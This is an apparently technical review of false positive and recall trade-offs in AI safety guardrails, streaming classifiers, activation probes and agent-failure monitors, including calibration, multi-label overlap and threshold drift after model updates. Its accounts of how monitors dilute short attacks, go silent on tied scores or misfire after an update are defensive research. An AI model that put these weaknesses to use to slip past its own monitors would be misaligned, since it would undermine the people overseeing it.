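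More checks did not always mean more false positives. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, which normally judges finished answers, wrongly flagged 20.2% of safe answers from Safe-RLHF, compared with 45.4% on StreamSafe, which includes written-out reasoning. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, wrongly flagged 29.3% on Safe-RLHF and 7.4% on StreamSafe. If the number of checks were the main cause, both models should have had higher false positive rates on the same dataset. How each model handles unfinished reasoning seems to matter more here.

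An obvious remedy is to train on unfinished answers, as SentGuard does. Its training data includes the harmless opening sentences of answers that later become harmful. Yu and colleagues found that it detected harm much earlier than a version trained only on complete answers. On WildGuardTest, the share of harmful answers caught within one sentence rose from 53.9% to 83.5%. They don't report false positives for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the training also reduces them.

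### Waiting for two flags in a row

To ignore isolated errors, Qwen3Guard-Stream waits for two flagged tokens in a row. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls this rule debouncing, a term engineers also use for ignoring the brief flicker of an electrical switch. A token counts as flagged if the guardrail classes it as unsafe or controversial.

How well the rule works depends on r, the chance that a falsely flagged token is followed by another. The rule suppresses a run of false flags only when the run is one token long, so it removes a fraction 1 − r of runs. If r is 0.9, the average run lasts ten tokens and the rule removes only one run in ten.

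In the earlier example of a 600-token answer with a 0.1% error rate per token, requiring two flags in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm from 45% to 0.06% if errors are independent. With r at 0.9, it cuts the chance only from 5.9% to 5.3%. Clustering has already gathered the false flags into fewer answers, and most of those answers have at least two in a row, so the rule removes few of the remaining false alarms.

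There are good reasons to expect long runs of flags. Each new token changes only a little of the text the classifier sees, so its output will often stay the same. The training labels also encourage this. To find where a harmful answer becomes harmful, the Qwen team had several language models continue the answer from each point. They looked for the first token at which at least 85% of the continuations were harmful or controversial and another model classified the text so far as unsafe. They then gave that token and every later one the same harmful label. A classifier trained on these labels learns to keep flagging once it has started, which is correct when the answer is harmful but can also prolong a false positive.

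In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream had a lower streaming false positive rate than Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen on all five test sets. The two models also differ in their training, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the debouncing rule. The Qwen team's evaluation of the streaming model uses the rule, and I know of no test without it.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, applied the same rule to StreamGuard, a guardrail that predicts how harmful an answer is likely to become. To create its training targets, they sampled 16 continuations from each of many points in an answer, scored them for harm, and averaged the scores. On the harmless answers in XSTest, the 8-billion-parameter version had a false positive rate of 4.5%, compared with 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B on its strict setting.

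The difference of 0.1 percentage points is not meaningful, because it amounts to less than one of the set's roughly 368 harmless answers. Oddly, Kavumba and colleagues report a higher false positive rate, 5.4%, for Qwen3Guard-Stream on its loose setting, which treats controversial text as safe and should therefore flag less. Gaps of a point or so in this test probably don't mean much. The answers also average only about 140 words, so the test is weak evidence of how the rule would perform on text of several thousand words.

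Changing the training target had a larger effect. When Kavumba and colleagues based the target on the most harmful continuation instead of the average, the false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 6.8%, and the share of harmful answers stopped on time rose from 92.6% to 95.1%. Basing it on the least harmful continuation lowered these rates to 4.1% and 82.5%. Using a maximum instead of an average catches more harm and raises more false alarms, even when it is used to set the training target.

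### Averages, maxima and rolling windows

The longest inputs are in Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Since the model computes these activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. These probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and each one turns the activations from up to a million tokens into a single score.

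The study comes close to a controlled test of length. Its long harmless prompts are ordinary coding requests like those in the short test, extended with related code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers chose each probe's threshold on short prompts and used the same threshold on the long ones.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
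|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Hard maximum | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Hard maximum on a probe trained with attention weighting | 1.88% | 44.0% | 0.0% |

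Averaging dilutes the signal, as it did in the one-pass tests on Wikipedia filler. A short attack hardly changes the mean of 900,000 scores, so the plain average missed nearly all of the attacks in long prompts. The attention-weighted average, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token, did only a little better unless the probe was trained on long prompts.

The hard maximum takes the highest token score, or adds up the maxima from several "heads" that learn to detect different signs of an attack. It missed almost no long attacks, but its false positives accumulated. If a short prompt counts as one check, the effective number of checks in a long prompt is about 27 for the hard maximum in the sixth row, about 31 for the one in the last row, and 1.8 for the ten-token windows.

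A version of the hard maximum with 20 heads was worse still, flagging 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of long ones. The exact figures for hard maxima are uncertain because some of these probes varied a lot between training runs, but the direction of the effect is consistent.

Kramár and colleagues, however, write that attention weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", and they offer the hard maximum as the remedy. But in their results, the attention-weighted probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so the maximum had no overtriggering to fix. They justify the maximum by saying it stops a long text from drowning out a small harmful part. The results support this reason, which explains why the maximum missed fewer attacks.

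In principle, a hard maximum could reduce false positives on texts that contain thousands of mildly suspicious tokens. A rule that gives those tokens a lot of weight may flag such a text, while a maximum depends only on the highest-scoring token. This reduction doesn't seem to have happened with these coding prompts.

Kramár and colleagues chose the probe with ten-token windows for their further experiments. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of neighbouring tokens, then takes the highest of those averages. The probe can detect an attack that dominates only ten tokens, and a single misjudged token has less influence because it is averaged with nine others.

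A simplified example shows why this can work so well. Suppose a harmless prompt has a million independent token scores that follow the standard normal distribution, and an attack raises the mean of each of ten neighbouring scores to 4. For a 1% false positive rate, a hard maximum needs a threshold of about 5.6 and catches the attack 42% of the time. Averaging ten scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.32, so windows of ten tokens can use a threshold of about 1.8 for the same false positive rate, and they catch the attack almost every time.

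Averaging has no benefit if all ten scores always rise and fall together, and both rules then catch the attack about 12% of the time. Requiring two flags in a row has the same weakness, though a longer window can withstand longer runs of errors. The low false positive rate in the table suggests that many of the probes' errors on code were brief spikes. On a morgue scene, a violence classifier might well make errors that last for paragraphs, and a ten-token window would do little to reduce them.

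A probe's results depend on how it is trained as well as on the rule for combining segment scores. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with ten-token windows and used a hard maximum at test time, it flagged only 1.9% of the long harmless prompts. The attention-weighted average that was also trained on long prompts did about as well as the windowed probe, but adding those prompts made training take 22 times as much compute.

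The false positive rate also depends on the subject of the text. On harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, the ten-token windows flagged 11.5% and the hard maximum in the last row flagged 70.5%. Either probe would therefore wrongly flag a security engineer far more often than someone asking an ordinary coding question of any length.

### Accumulation under a fixed threshold

None of the experiments on filler or probes made the threshold stricter as the text grew, so they measure how fast errors accumulate without correcting for the number of checks. A team that calibrates on whole long documents should see a lower false positive rate and lower recall.

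The long texts are also artificial. The rise from 22% to 75% comes from tests on harmless passages inserted into encyclopedia articles, and the million-token prompts are coding requests with whole repositories attached. In a real novel, the violent scenes belong to the same story and may resemble one another, so false flags could cluster more than they do in these assembled texts. A better test would run one guardrail, at one threshold, on long documents that people wrote and reviewers judged harmless. It would check each document whole, in segments and after every sentence.

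Such a test would also need separate scores for each kind of harm. In these experiments, the guardrails classify each segment only as safe or unsafe, and the probes test only for cyberattacks. The number of segments varies from one to 512 while the number of harm labels stays fixed, so the results cover only one of the two factors that multiply to give the novelist's chapter its 200 checks.

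## Evidence on adding harm labels

If the segments stay fixed, each new harm label should raise the document-level false positive rate or leave it unchanged. There is very little direct evidence on how large the rise is, and no published study seems to have tested one set of harmless documents while adding labels one at a time. The closest results come from guardrails that check short actions against 23 rules.

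### Checking one action against 23 rules

In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested guardrails for AI agents that write code and run commands on a user's computer. Each guardrail scores a proposed action against 23 rules, such as one on permanently deleting data, and a harmless action counts as interrupted if any score reaches 0.5. This is the OR rule applied to 23 labels and one segment. Beno's company, Agent Approve, makes a product of this kind.

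Most of the models return a probability for every rule in a single pass, without writing any text. Given only a one-sentence definition of each rule, the eight best models had false positive rates of 1.2–2.7% per rule and interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules usually lowered both rates.

| Model | Per rule, definitions only | Harmless actions interrupted | Per rule, with examples | Harmless actions interrupted |
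|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 2.49% | 30.6% | 0.83% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 2.70% | 21.8% | 1.24% | 11.5% |
| Liquid d1 | 1.99% | 28.6% | 1.39% | 24.2% |
| Liquid d1-ultra | 1.54% | 16.3% | 0.23% | 6.0% |

The number of rules is the same throughout, so Jev 1.14's fall from 30.6% to 4.8% comes from the wording. Its recall also rose, from 89.3% to 98.2%. Part of the improvement may be an artefact, because the correct answers follow the fuller wording, and some answers counted as errors under the short definitions may be reasonable readings of a vague rule. Even so, one vague label could easily produce more false positives than several precise ones.

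We can't tell from these figures how often the rules err together, because the per-rule rates and the interruption rate cover different sets of actions. With examples, Liquid d1-ultra's 23 per-rule rates add up to 5.3%, but it interrupted 6.0% of harmless actions. By Boole's inequality, the interruption rate couldn't exceed that sum if both described the same actions. The per-rule rates also count false flags on other actions, including hazardous ones that break a different rule, and only about a quarter of the judgments behind them concern the 252 harmless actions.

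The per-rule rate is also a poor guide to which model interrupts more. With examples, OpenAI Decisions and Liquid d1 had similar rates per rule, but Liquid d1 interrupted twice as many harmless actions. Beno advises developers to measure interruptions per action instead.

The test didn't vary the number of rules, but its dataset and code are public, so another team could repeat it with one, five or ten rules. Language models wrote and labelled the synthetic actions used in the test.

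### Exact agreement across policies

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models classify text under a written policy, so a developer can add a label by writing another policy. In *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), OpenAI describes a test in which both models, a larger and a smaller one, received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model.

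The remaining 53.7% includes every answer that doesn't exactly match the correct labels, so it is not a false positive rate. If the larger model correctly flags a threat as violence but also flags it as self-harm, the answer counts as wrong, even though blocking the text is right. An answer that misses a violation also counts as wrong. A guardrail that never flagged anything would have a document-level false positive rate of zero, and its exact agreement would equal the share of harmless texts in the test.

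Exact agreement also tends to fall as policies are added, even if the model judges each policy equally well. With ten policies and independent errors, an accuracy of 92.6% per policy would give exact agreement of 46.3%. The ten policies are illustrative, because OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies or the share of harmless texts.

Comparing guardrails that cover different numbers of harms doesn't isolate the effect of adding labels either. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that four dedicated guardrails raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, whose false alarm rate averaged 32.9%. One of the four, ShieldGemma, covers only four types of harm and missed most of the harmful texts in one benchmark. Its narrow coverage may help explain its low false alarm rate, but its training may also contribute.

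### Separate outputs, separate calls and joint calls

A guardrail can have one shared model with a separate output for each label. All the outputs then depend on the same representation of the text, so one misleading phrase can raise several scores. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a classifier with 14 harm categories, finds that many of the classifier's false positives come from surface word cues without enough attention to context. False flags with a shared cause tend to fall on the same documents, so they add less to the document-level false positive rate than flags on different documents would. Adding an output without retraining the shared model leaves the old scores unchanged, so the document-level rate can't fall.

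A team can also call a model once per policy. OpenAI has published six policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects from graphic violence to age-restricted goods, as prompts that developers can use with gpt-oss-safeguard. If each prompt runs separately, a new policy can't change the verdicts on the old ones. Random variation between calls may make errors overlap less, though calls to the same model will still share its systematic errors. Using a different model for each policy would probably reduce the overlap further, and so wrongly block more documents at the same error rate per policy.

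With a joint call, the model reads all the policies together and returns a list of violations or a single verdict. Adding a policy can change the verdicts on the others in either direction. *PASTA* (2026) describes a tool for checking AI documentation against regulations. It reports that beyond 15 comparisons per request, outputs became shorter and less accurate, and often left out key policy details. In moderation, this kind of failure would probably cause more missed violations than false positives.

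Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, asked models whether a conversation broke any rule in a policy. The accuracy of Qwen3, a general-purpose model, fell as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. However, the longer policies were tested on different conversations, and accuracy doesn't separate false positives from missed violations.

GPT-4o labeled their training data by judging each rule separately, and one broken rule was enough to label a conversation as a violation, so its false positives would also accumulate in the labels for long policies. Three people checked 743 of the harder examples and largely agreed with the labels (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.85 out of 1), so the effect is probably modest.

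*LPG* (2026) gives some evidence that a joint verdict on several labels differs from what separate checks of each label would give. The researchers took texts that broke a policy and deleted only the broken rules from the policy, which made the texts harmless under the remaining rules. The verdict changed to safe in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B and in 82% when that model reasoned first, but only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guardrail. Removing a label from a joint prompt may therefore leave many of its flags in place. The texts were harmful under the original policy, so the effect on a cookbook or an ordinary crime novel is likely to be much smaller.

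*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared joint and separate calls on the same models. It measured how often a model identified exactly which rules were broken, using policies of about 16 independent rules.

| Model | One joint call | One call per rule |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 47.8% |

Hoover and colleagues write that general-purpose models perform best when they judge one rule at a time, but GPT-5.5 did worse that way here. Separate calls did help both models when rules had exceptions and conditions, raising GPT-5.5 from 35.3% to 51.5%. Those calls also included the relevant parts of the policy, already organised, so splitting up the rules may not fully explain the improvement.

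The comparison can't show which design blocks more harmless documents, because its conversations break between five and seven rules on average. A team choosing between the designs would have to run its own test on harmless documents.

A team can also limit which texts it checks against a new policy. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first, then uses a slower reasoning model to review the text they flag. A policy added to the slower model can produce false positives only on text the classifiers have already flagged.

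### False positives by subject

The number of false positives a new label adds also depends on what people write about. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails in *Poly-Guard* on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains. They extracted rules from over 150 policy documents and used language models to write texts that broke each rule. They then generated harmless counterparts on the same topics, so the harmless texts are unusually difficult to classify.

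The false positive rates below are approximations calculated from the published F1 scores and recall, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts in each domain.

| Guardrail | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity | Social media messaging | EU data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1% | 3% | 29% | 39% | 81% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 4% | 11% | 22% | 48% | 37% |
| LLM Guard | 0.4% | 1% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

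False positive rates also vary by category within a domain. On texts based on the rules of Discord, a chat platform, the same calculation gives WildGuard a rate of about 29% for self-harm and 69% for privacy violations. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail averaged 10.9% across 16 categories from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, with rates ranging from 0% to 33.3%.

Each of these 16 rates is the share of harmless texts about a particular risk that the guardrail flags for any reason. If Bedrock flags a harmless question about money laundering as fraud, the error counts under money laundering. The rates are already document-level, each for a different kind of text, so they can't be added up as if they were the false positive rates of 16 separate labels, and Bedrock's would sum to an impossible 174%.

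To measure how many false positives one label adds, Kang and colleagues would have to record which label caused each flag and run every label on the same mixture of texts. Their results suggest that the number depends heavily on the mixture. A privacy label might add almost no false positives on cookbooks but many on a forum where people ask how to remove their address from a website.

### How much labels overlap

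Suppose a new label wrongly flags a share f of harmless documents, and other labels already flag a share o of those. Adding the label raises the document-level false positive rate by

f × (1 − o)

There seem to be no published measurements of o for false flags, but several datasets show how often labels overlap on harmful comments. *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022) reports 7,459 toxic comments, 2,244 insults and 28 threats. All the insults and threats are also toxic, and 25 of the threats are also insults.

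If a system starts with the toxicity label, it flags 7,459 comments, and adding the insult and threat labels doesn't flag any more. If it starts with threat, it flags 28 comments. Adding insult then flags 2,219 more, and adding toxicity flags another 5,212. The total is 7,459 in either order, but the number of comments each label adds depends on which labels came before it.

False flags might overlap in a similar way. Suppose, using invented rates, that the toxicity label wrongly flags 1% of harmless comments and a new insult label wrongly flags 0.3%.

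| Overlap of the insult label's false flags with toxicity | Added by the insult label | Combined false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 points | 1.0% |
| Two-thirds | 0.1 points | 1.1% |
| Independent errors | 0.297 points | 1.297% |
| None | 0.3 points | 1.3% |

A team can't tell which row applies from how much the labels overlap on harmful comments. A real insult is usually toxic as well, but a classifier might wrongly flag friendly teasing as an insult without also flagging it as toxic.

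Harm labels also overlap substantially in other datasets. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people could choose several labels for each comment they found toxic. They marked 67% of these comments as insults, 52% as profanity and 51% as identity attacks, so the average toxic comment had at least 1.7 labels.

Correlations can make the overlap between harm labels look smaller than it is. *Toxic Comments Hunter* (2022) finds positive but fairly low correlations between six labels on Wikipedia comments. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020), which also uses Wikipedia comments with these labels, counts 21,384 toxic comments and 689 threats. Even if every threat were also toxic, the correlation between the two labels could be no higher than about 0.18, because so few toxic comments are threats. In that case, the threat label would add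 no new flags, but a team that saw the low correlation might expect it to add many.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure how many false positives extra labels add by testing 10,000 harmless, human-reviewed documents with a realistic mix of subjects. They would keep the segments fixed and set every label's threshold in advance, whether or not the labels had equal shares of the error budget. They would then add ten labels one at a time, in many different orders, and count the newly flagged documents at each step. Averaging a label's count across orders would be a fairer measure of its effect than using only its count when added last.

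For a classifier with fixed outputs, the researchers would need to score the documents only once, because they could calculate the results for every order from the same scores. Checking each policy in a separate call would take ten calls per document if each call covered the whole text. Checking policies jointly would take more, since each new set of policies needs its own call. Adding ten policies one at a time in twenty different orders would take 200 calls per document, or two million in all. Beno made 1.43 million calls for about $944, so this could be affordable with similar models, though longer documents would cost more.

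A useful label may have a very low false positive rate, so measuring it takes many documents. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial safety service on six kinds of harm and found no false positives for three of them. But it used only 115 to 118 harmless English texts for each kind, so the true rate for those three could still be as high as 3.2%. Even with 10,000 documents, a label that raises the document-level false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points would add only about ten flagged documents, and chance could easily make that four or sixteen.

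For joint calls, the researchers should also add a rule that none of the documents could plausibly break, such as a ban on Morse code. If more documents were then flagged, the longer prompt would be causing false positives. They would need to repeat some calls without the extra rule, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

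## Tests of calibrated thresholds on new data

The guarantee for a threshold calibrated on whole harmless documents holds only for new documents that are exchangeable with the calibration set, and it does not cover recall. A calibrated guardrail can therefore fail because the calibration set was too small, the data or the model changed afterwards, or harmful documents don't score higher than harmless ones.

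A team can usually tell which of these has happened by measuring error rates. If the false positive rate is off target even on fresh documents from the calibration source, the calibration set was probably too small. If the rate is on target there but not on live traffic, the live traffic is not exchangeable with the calibration data, and the team needs to recalibrate. If the rate is on target on both but recall is still low, the scores don't separate harmful text from harmless text, and the team needs a better classifier.

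### Fresh examples from the same source

The easiest way to test a threshold is to calibrate it on one part of a dataset and try it on another. Schirmer and colleagues did this with three datasets. They counted at most one false alarm per solution, conversation or answer, however many times the monitor checked it, so these are document-level tests.

The first dataset, MATH, tests correctness instead of harm. A language model solves a problem step by step, and after each step a second model estimates whether the solution is still right. Stopping a correct solution is a false alarm. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. The second dataset contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn. The third dataset, FineHarm, contains single answers. A small classifier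 trained on FineHarm's own training examples scored them token by token.

Schirmer and colleagues compared four monitors. Two applied a threshold to the raw score, one with control on average and one with high-confidence control. The other two used e-processes, which accumulate evidence from step to step. One raised an alarm at the theoretical threshold of 1/α, and the other at a threshold calibrated on past runs.

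Three of the four kept false alarms within their targets on all the data. The fourth, the e-process with the theoretical limit, exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. As in Sadhuka and colleagues' tests, the monitor relied on estimated likelihood ratios. These may have been harder to estimate for Mistral because its low success rate left few correct solutions to learn from.

No monitor had the best recall on every dataset. On MATH, the e-process with the theoretical limit caught the most wrong solutions at low targets, but it missed those targets on Mistral's solutions. The calibrated e-process did about as well there as the high-confidence threshold on raw scores. The calibrated e-process did best on the conversations, and the two raw-score thresholds did best on FineHarm.

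The raw-score thresholds raised alarms earlier on all three datasets. On MATH, they stopped wrong solutions about halfway through, while the e-processes stopped them much later. This comparison may slightly favor the raw-score thresholds, because each monitor's average delay includes only the failures it caught. A monitor that also catches difficult cases, but late, will have a longer average delay even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

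The choice of score mattered more than the choice of monitor. Recall was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the classifier had been trained for the task, but stayed below 80% on the conversations, which were scored by Llama Guard without such training. The false alarm rate was on target in both cases, so the difference was visible only in recall. On MATH, Schirmer and colleagues also tried scoring each step without a second model, using the lowest probability that Mistral had given to any token in the step. At a false alarm target of about 30%, recall was around 50% with this score, compared with over 90% with the second model.

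They also calibrated thresholds on wrong solutions, to limit the share of failures the monitor misses. This worked too, but the false alarm rate was high when the permitted miss rate was low. A moderation team might want such a limit for sexual content involving minors, but it would then have no control over how false positives grow with text length.

These results confirm that the calibration works when its assumptions hold. But the comparison of scores used targets from 5% to 50%, and even blocking 5% of harmless chapters would frustrate many novelists.

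### Coarse scores and silent guardrails

A guardrail can also meet its false positive target by never flagging anything. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built monitors that warn when an AI agent's run is heading for failure. A false alarm is a warning during a run that ends in success, so the error rates are per run. The target false alarm rate was 10%.

Among the monitors they tested were finite automata, which are simple machines with a small number of states. Each step of the agent moves the automaton to a state, and each state has one fixed risk score. Huang and colleagues trained 48 of them, using four sets of tasks, four size limits and three training runs for each combination. Of these, 25 raised no alarm on any test run, including all twelve for WebArena, a set of browser tasks. The automata worked well on τ²-Bench, which consists of dialogues in which the agent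 uses tools. With up to 16 states, they caught 83.7% of failing runs there and had a false alarm rate of 8.8%. (That recall includes warnings at the final step, when it is too late to intervene.)

The automata raised no alarms on WebArena because many runs had tied scores. The WebArena calibration set had 136 successful runs, and a 10% target allows at most twelve of them to score above the threshold. In a second group of automata, which were built differently but also raised no alarms on WebArena, between 15 and 62 of the 136 runs reached the highest-risk state and therefore shared the maximum score. A threshold below that score would flag at least 15 successful runs, so the threshold has to be at least as high as the maximum score. The monitor then never raises an alarm, because no run can score above the threshold.

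Many moderation services return a severity level, such as low, medium or high, instead of a fine-grained score, and guardrails that use them could also end up flagging nothing. This is more likely with longer texts. Suppose 1 in 1,000 checks on harmless text returns "high". A guardrail with one label and a 1% false-positive target can flag "high" on single segments. But with 200 independent checks per chapter, 18.1% of harmless chapters contain at least one "high", so a guardrail calibrated on chapters with the same target can't flag anything.

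The automata were silent even though they ranked the runs fairly well. The second group ranked runs 90–97% as well as Huang and colleagues' main monitor, a neural network whose maximum scores on the 136 runs were almost all different. At its shortest warning window, the network caught 51% of failing WebArena runs before the final step, with a false alarm rate of 7.4%. Finer scores also helped the automata. On a set of coding tasks, merging fewer states increased their size from 9–14 states to 80–167 and cut the number of silent automata from 13 to one, while ranking quality hardly changed.

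If a guardrail's scores can't be made finer, a team could break ties at random. In the chapter example, the team would flag about one in 18 of the chapters that contain a "high". That meets the 1% target but catches only about one in 18 of the harmful chapters at that level. A better tie-breaker would probably be a second measure chosen in advance, such as the number of segments rated "high".

Ties can also cause the opposite error, too many alarms. Huang and colleagues set each threshold just above the tied score, by the smallest step the computer could represent. Their original code then compared the numbers at lower precision, which rounded the step away. Tied runs therefore counted as alarms, which made both the false alarm rate and recall too high for several automata. A team can catch this bug by running the finished guardrail on its calibration documents and counting the flags.

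### One or two high scores

With only 136 successful runs, a stricter target would make the WebArena threshold depend on very few of them. At a 10% target, the 13th-highest run maximum sets the threshold. At 2%, the second-highest would set it, and at 1%, the highest would.

Larger calibration and test sets give steadier results, but these can still mislead. On τ²-Bench, all 18 versions of Huang and colleagues' neural network exceeded the 10% target, with averages between 10.8% and 13.1% for different warning windows. All 18 versions used the same calibration set and the same test set, each with 718 successful runs. Chance variation in those two sets would typically move the measured rate by about 1.6 percentage points, so the results are closer to one unlucky draw than to 18 separate failures. Chance may not be the full explanation, because the highest average is about two standard deviations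 above the target and the published rates leave out alarms at the final step. Repeating the test with new random splits would show whether it is.

### Model updates under a fixed threshold

A well-calibrated threshold can become wrong if the model behind the scores changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this with probes that read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They scored each prompt once, so the results apply to single prompts, not to documents or conversations.

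The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of their 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table shows five of the comparisons. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The change in false positives is an average over many random splits of the harmless prompts.

| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Recall | AUROC |
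|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat models | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

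AUROC barely changed in any of the 18 comparisons, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In the normal model, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. If all scores rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it.

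Real updates also changed how widely the scores spread. For 63 combinations of update and layer, Shire and Kim tried to explain the new false positive rates by simple changes in the scores of harmless text. Estimates based only on the shift in the mean were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 73% of cases. Including the change in spread raised this to 90.5%.

It is less clear how often this would happen to a deployed guardrail. Eight of the eleven large changes come from a first set of nine comparisons, most of which replace a base model with its chat version. Few companies would make that change under a working guardrail. In the second set, mostly updates from one chat model to another, three of nine comparisons showed a large change. Both increases in that set occurred where the prompt format had also changed, for example because the new version adds a default system message. The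 results can't show whether the new weights or the new format moved the scores.

Stricter thresholds are more fragile. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons with the stricter target, but in only five with a 5% target. This is a problem for long documents, which need thresholds far out in the tail of the harmless scores. In the normal model with 200 independent checks, a 1% document-level target puts the threshold at 3.89 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises all harmless scores by the same 1.3 standard deviations as before, each check's false positive rate rises from 0.005% to 0.48%, and the guardrail blocks about 62% of harmless chapters. The same update would multiply false positives by 15 on single prompts and by about 62 on chapters. Nobody seems to have tested this effect on real documents.

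A small calibration set can make such a change hard to detect. In the first set of comparisons, Shire and Kim calibrated on 1,000 harmless prompts, so roughly the tenth-highest score determined the 1% threshold. For seven updates tested on the same dataset, they checked whether the old threshold missed its target by more after the update than it had by chance before. It clearly did for only two updates at the 1% target, but for six at the 5% target.

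### Resetting the threshold

A team that has kept its harmless texts can easily reset the threshold. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with each updated model and set a new 1% threshold. In the nine comparisons where they report the result, the false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. They did not need to label the prompts again, because the prompts were still harmless.

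In the worst case, the Mistral update, recall rose from 39.6% to 79.1% under the old threshold. Resetting the threshold also cut recall to 35.1%, so the apparent gain came entirely from the old threshold allowing too many false positives after the update.

A team that calibrates on chapters can do the same by storing the full texts, not just their maximum scores, and rerunning the whole guardrail on them after every update. For 999 chapters of 20 segments each, that means scoring 19,980 segments, which costs most companies very little.

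The team also needs a way to detect when an update has done damage. Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer, counting a case as damaged if the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved. A rule based on drops in AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the damaged cases. Comparing how many stored harmless prompts crossed the old threshold before and after the update flagged 93.6% of them and correctly cleared 88.6% of the undamaged cases. A general statistical test for any change in the scores flagged 96.6% of the damaged cases, but also nearly half of the undamaged ones.

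Recalibrating on live traffic needs no stored texts and follows the traffic as it changes. One version keeps the share of flagged prompts constant, so if the old threshold flagged 2% of traffic, the new one does too. Shire and Kim found that this worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, with false positives at 0.98 to 1.09 times the target. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the false positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target, and recall fell to between 20.5% and 32.0%. The additional harmful prompts took up more of the fixed share of flags, which raised the threshold and made the guardrail more permissive as harmful traffic increased. To avoid this, someone has to pick out a sample of the new traffic that is known to be harmless.

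Stored texts have the opposite weakness, since they can't show that users have started writing about something else. Shire and Kim tested a guardrail with a probe at one of Mistral's middle layers and a 1% threshold set on more general prompts. It flagged 5.3% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming vocabulary, even before the update, and 48.0% afterwards. Resetting the threshold on the general prompts would correct for the update, but people who write prompts like XSTest's would still see a higher rate of false positives than other users.

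### Conversations from other sources

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) gives the clearest conversation-level example of a threshold failing. Its guardrails are designed to detect harm that builds up gradually, such as a dangerous request split into innocent-looking questions. Each turn updates a risk score, and the guardrail decides whether to flag the conversation based on the highest score.

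Mishra and colleagues' benchmark has 1,200 conversations of eight user turns each. Half build up to something harmful, and the other half are harmless counterparts on the same topics. The test set contains 120 of each. They chose the thresholds on separate conversations from the same benchmark, aiming to catch 90% of the harmful ones rather than to limit false positives.

A weighted sum of three warning signs (drift from the original topic, accumulation of sensitive facts, and a decline in refusals) flagged 80 of the 120 harmless conversations. A neural network that combined the same signs with other features of the conversation flagged only one. When the researchers removed the signs for sensitive facts and refusals from the network's input, it flagged all 120.

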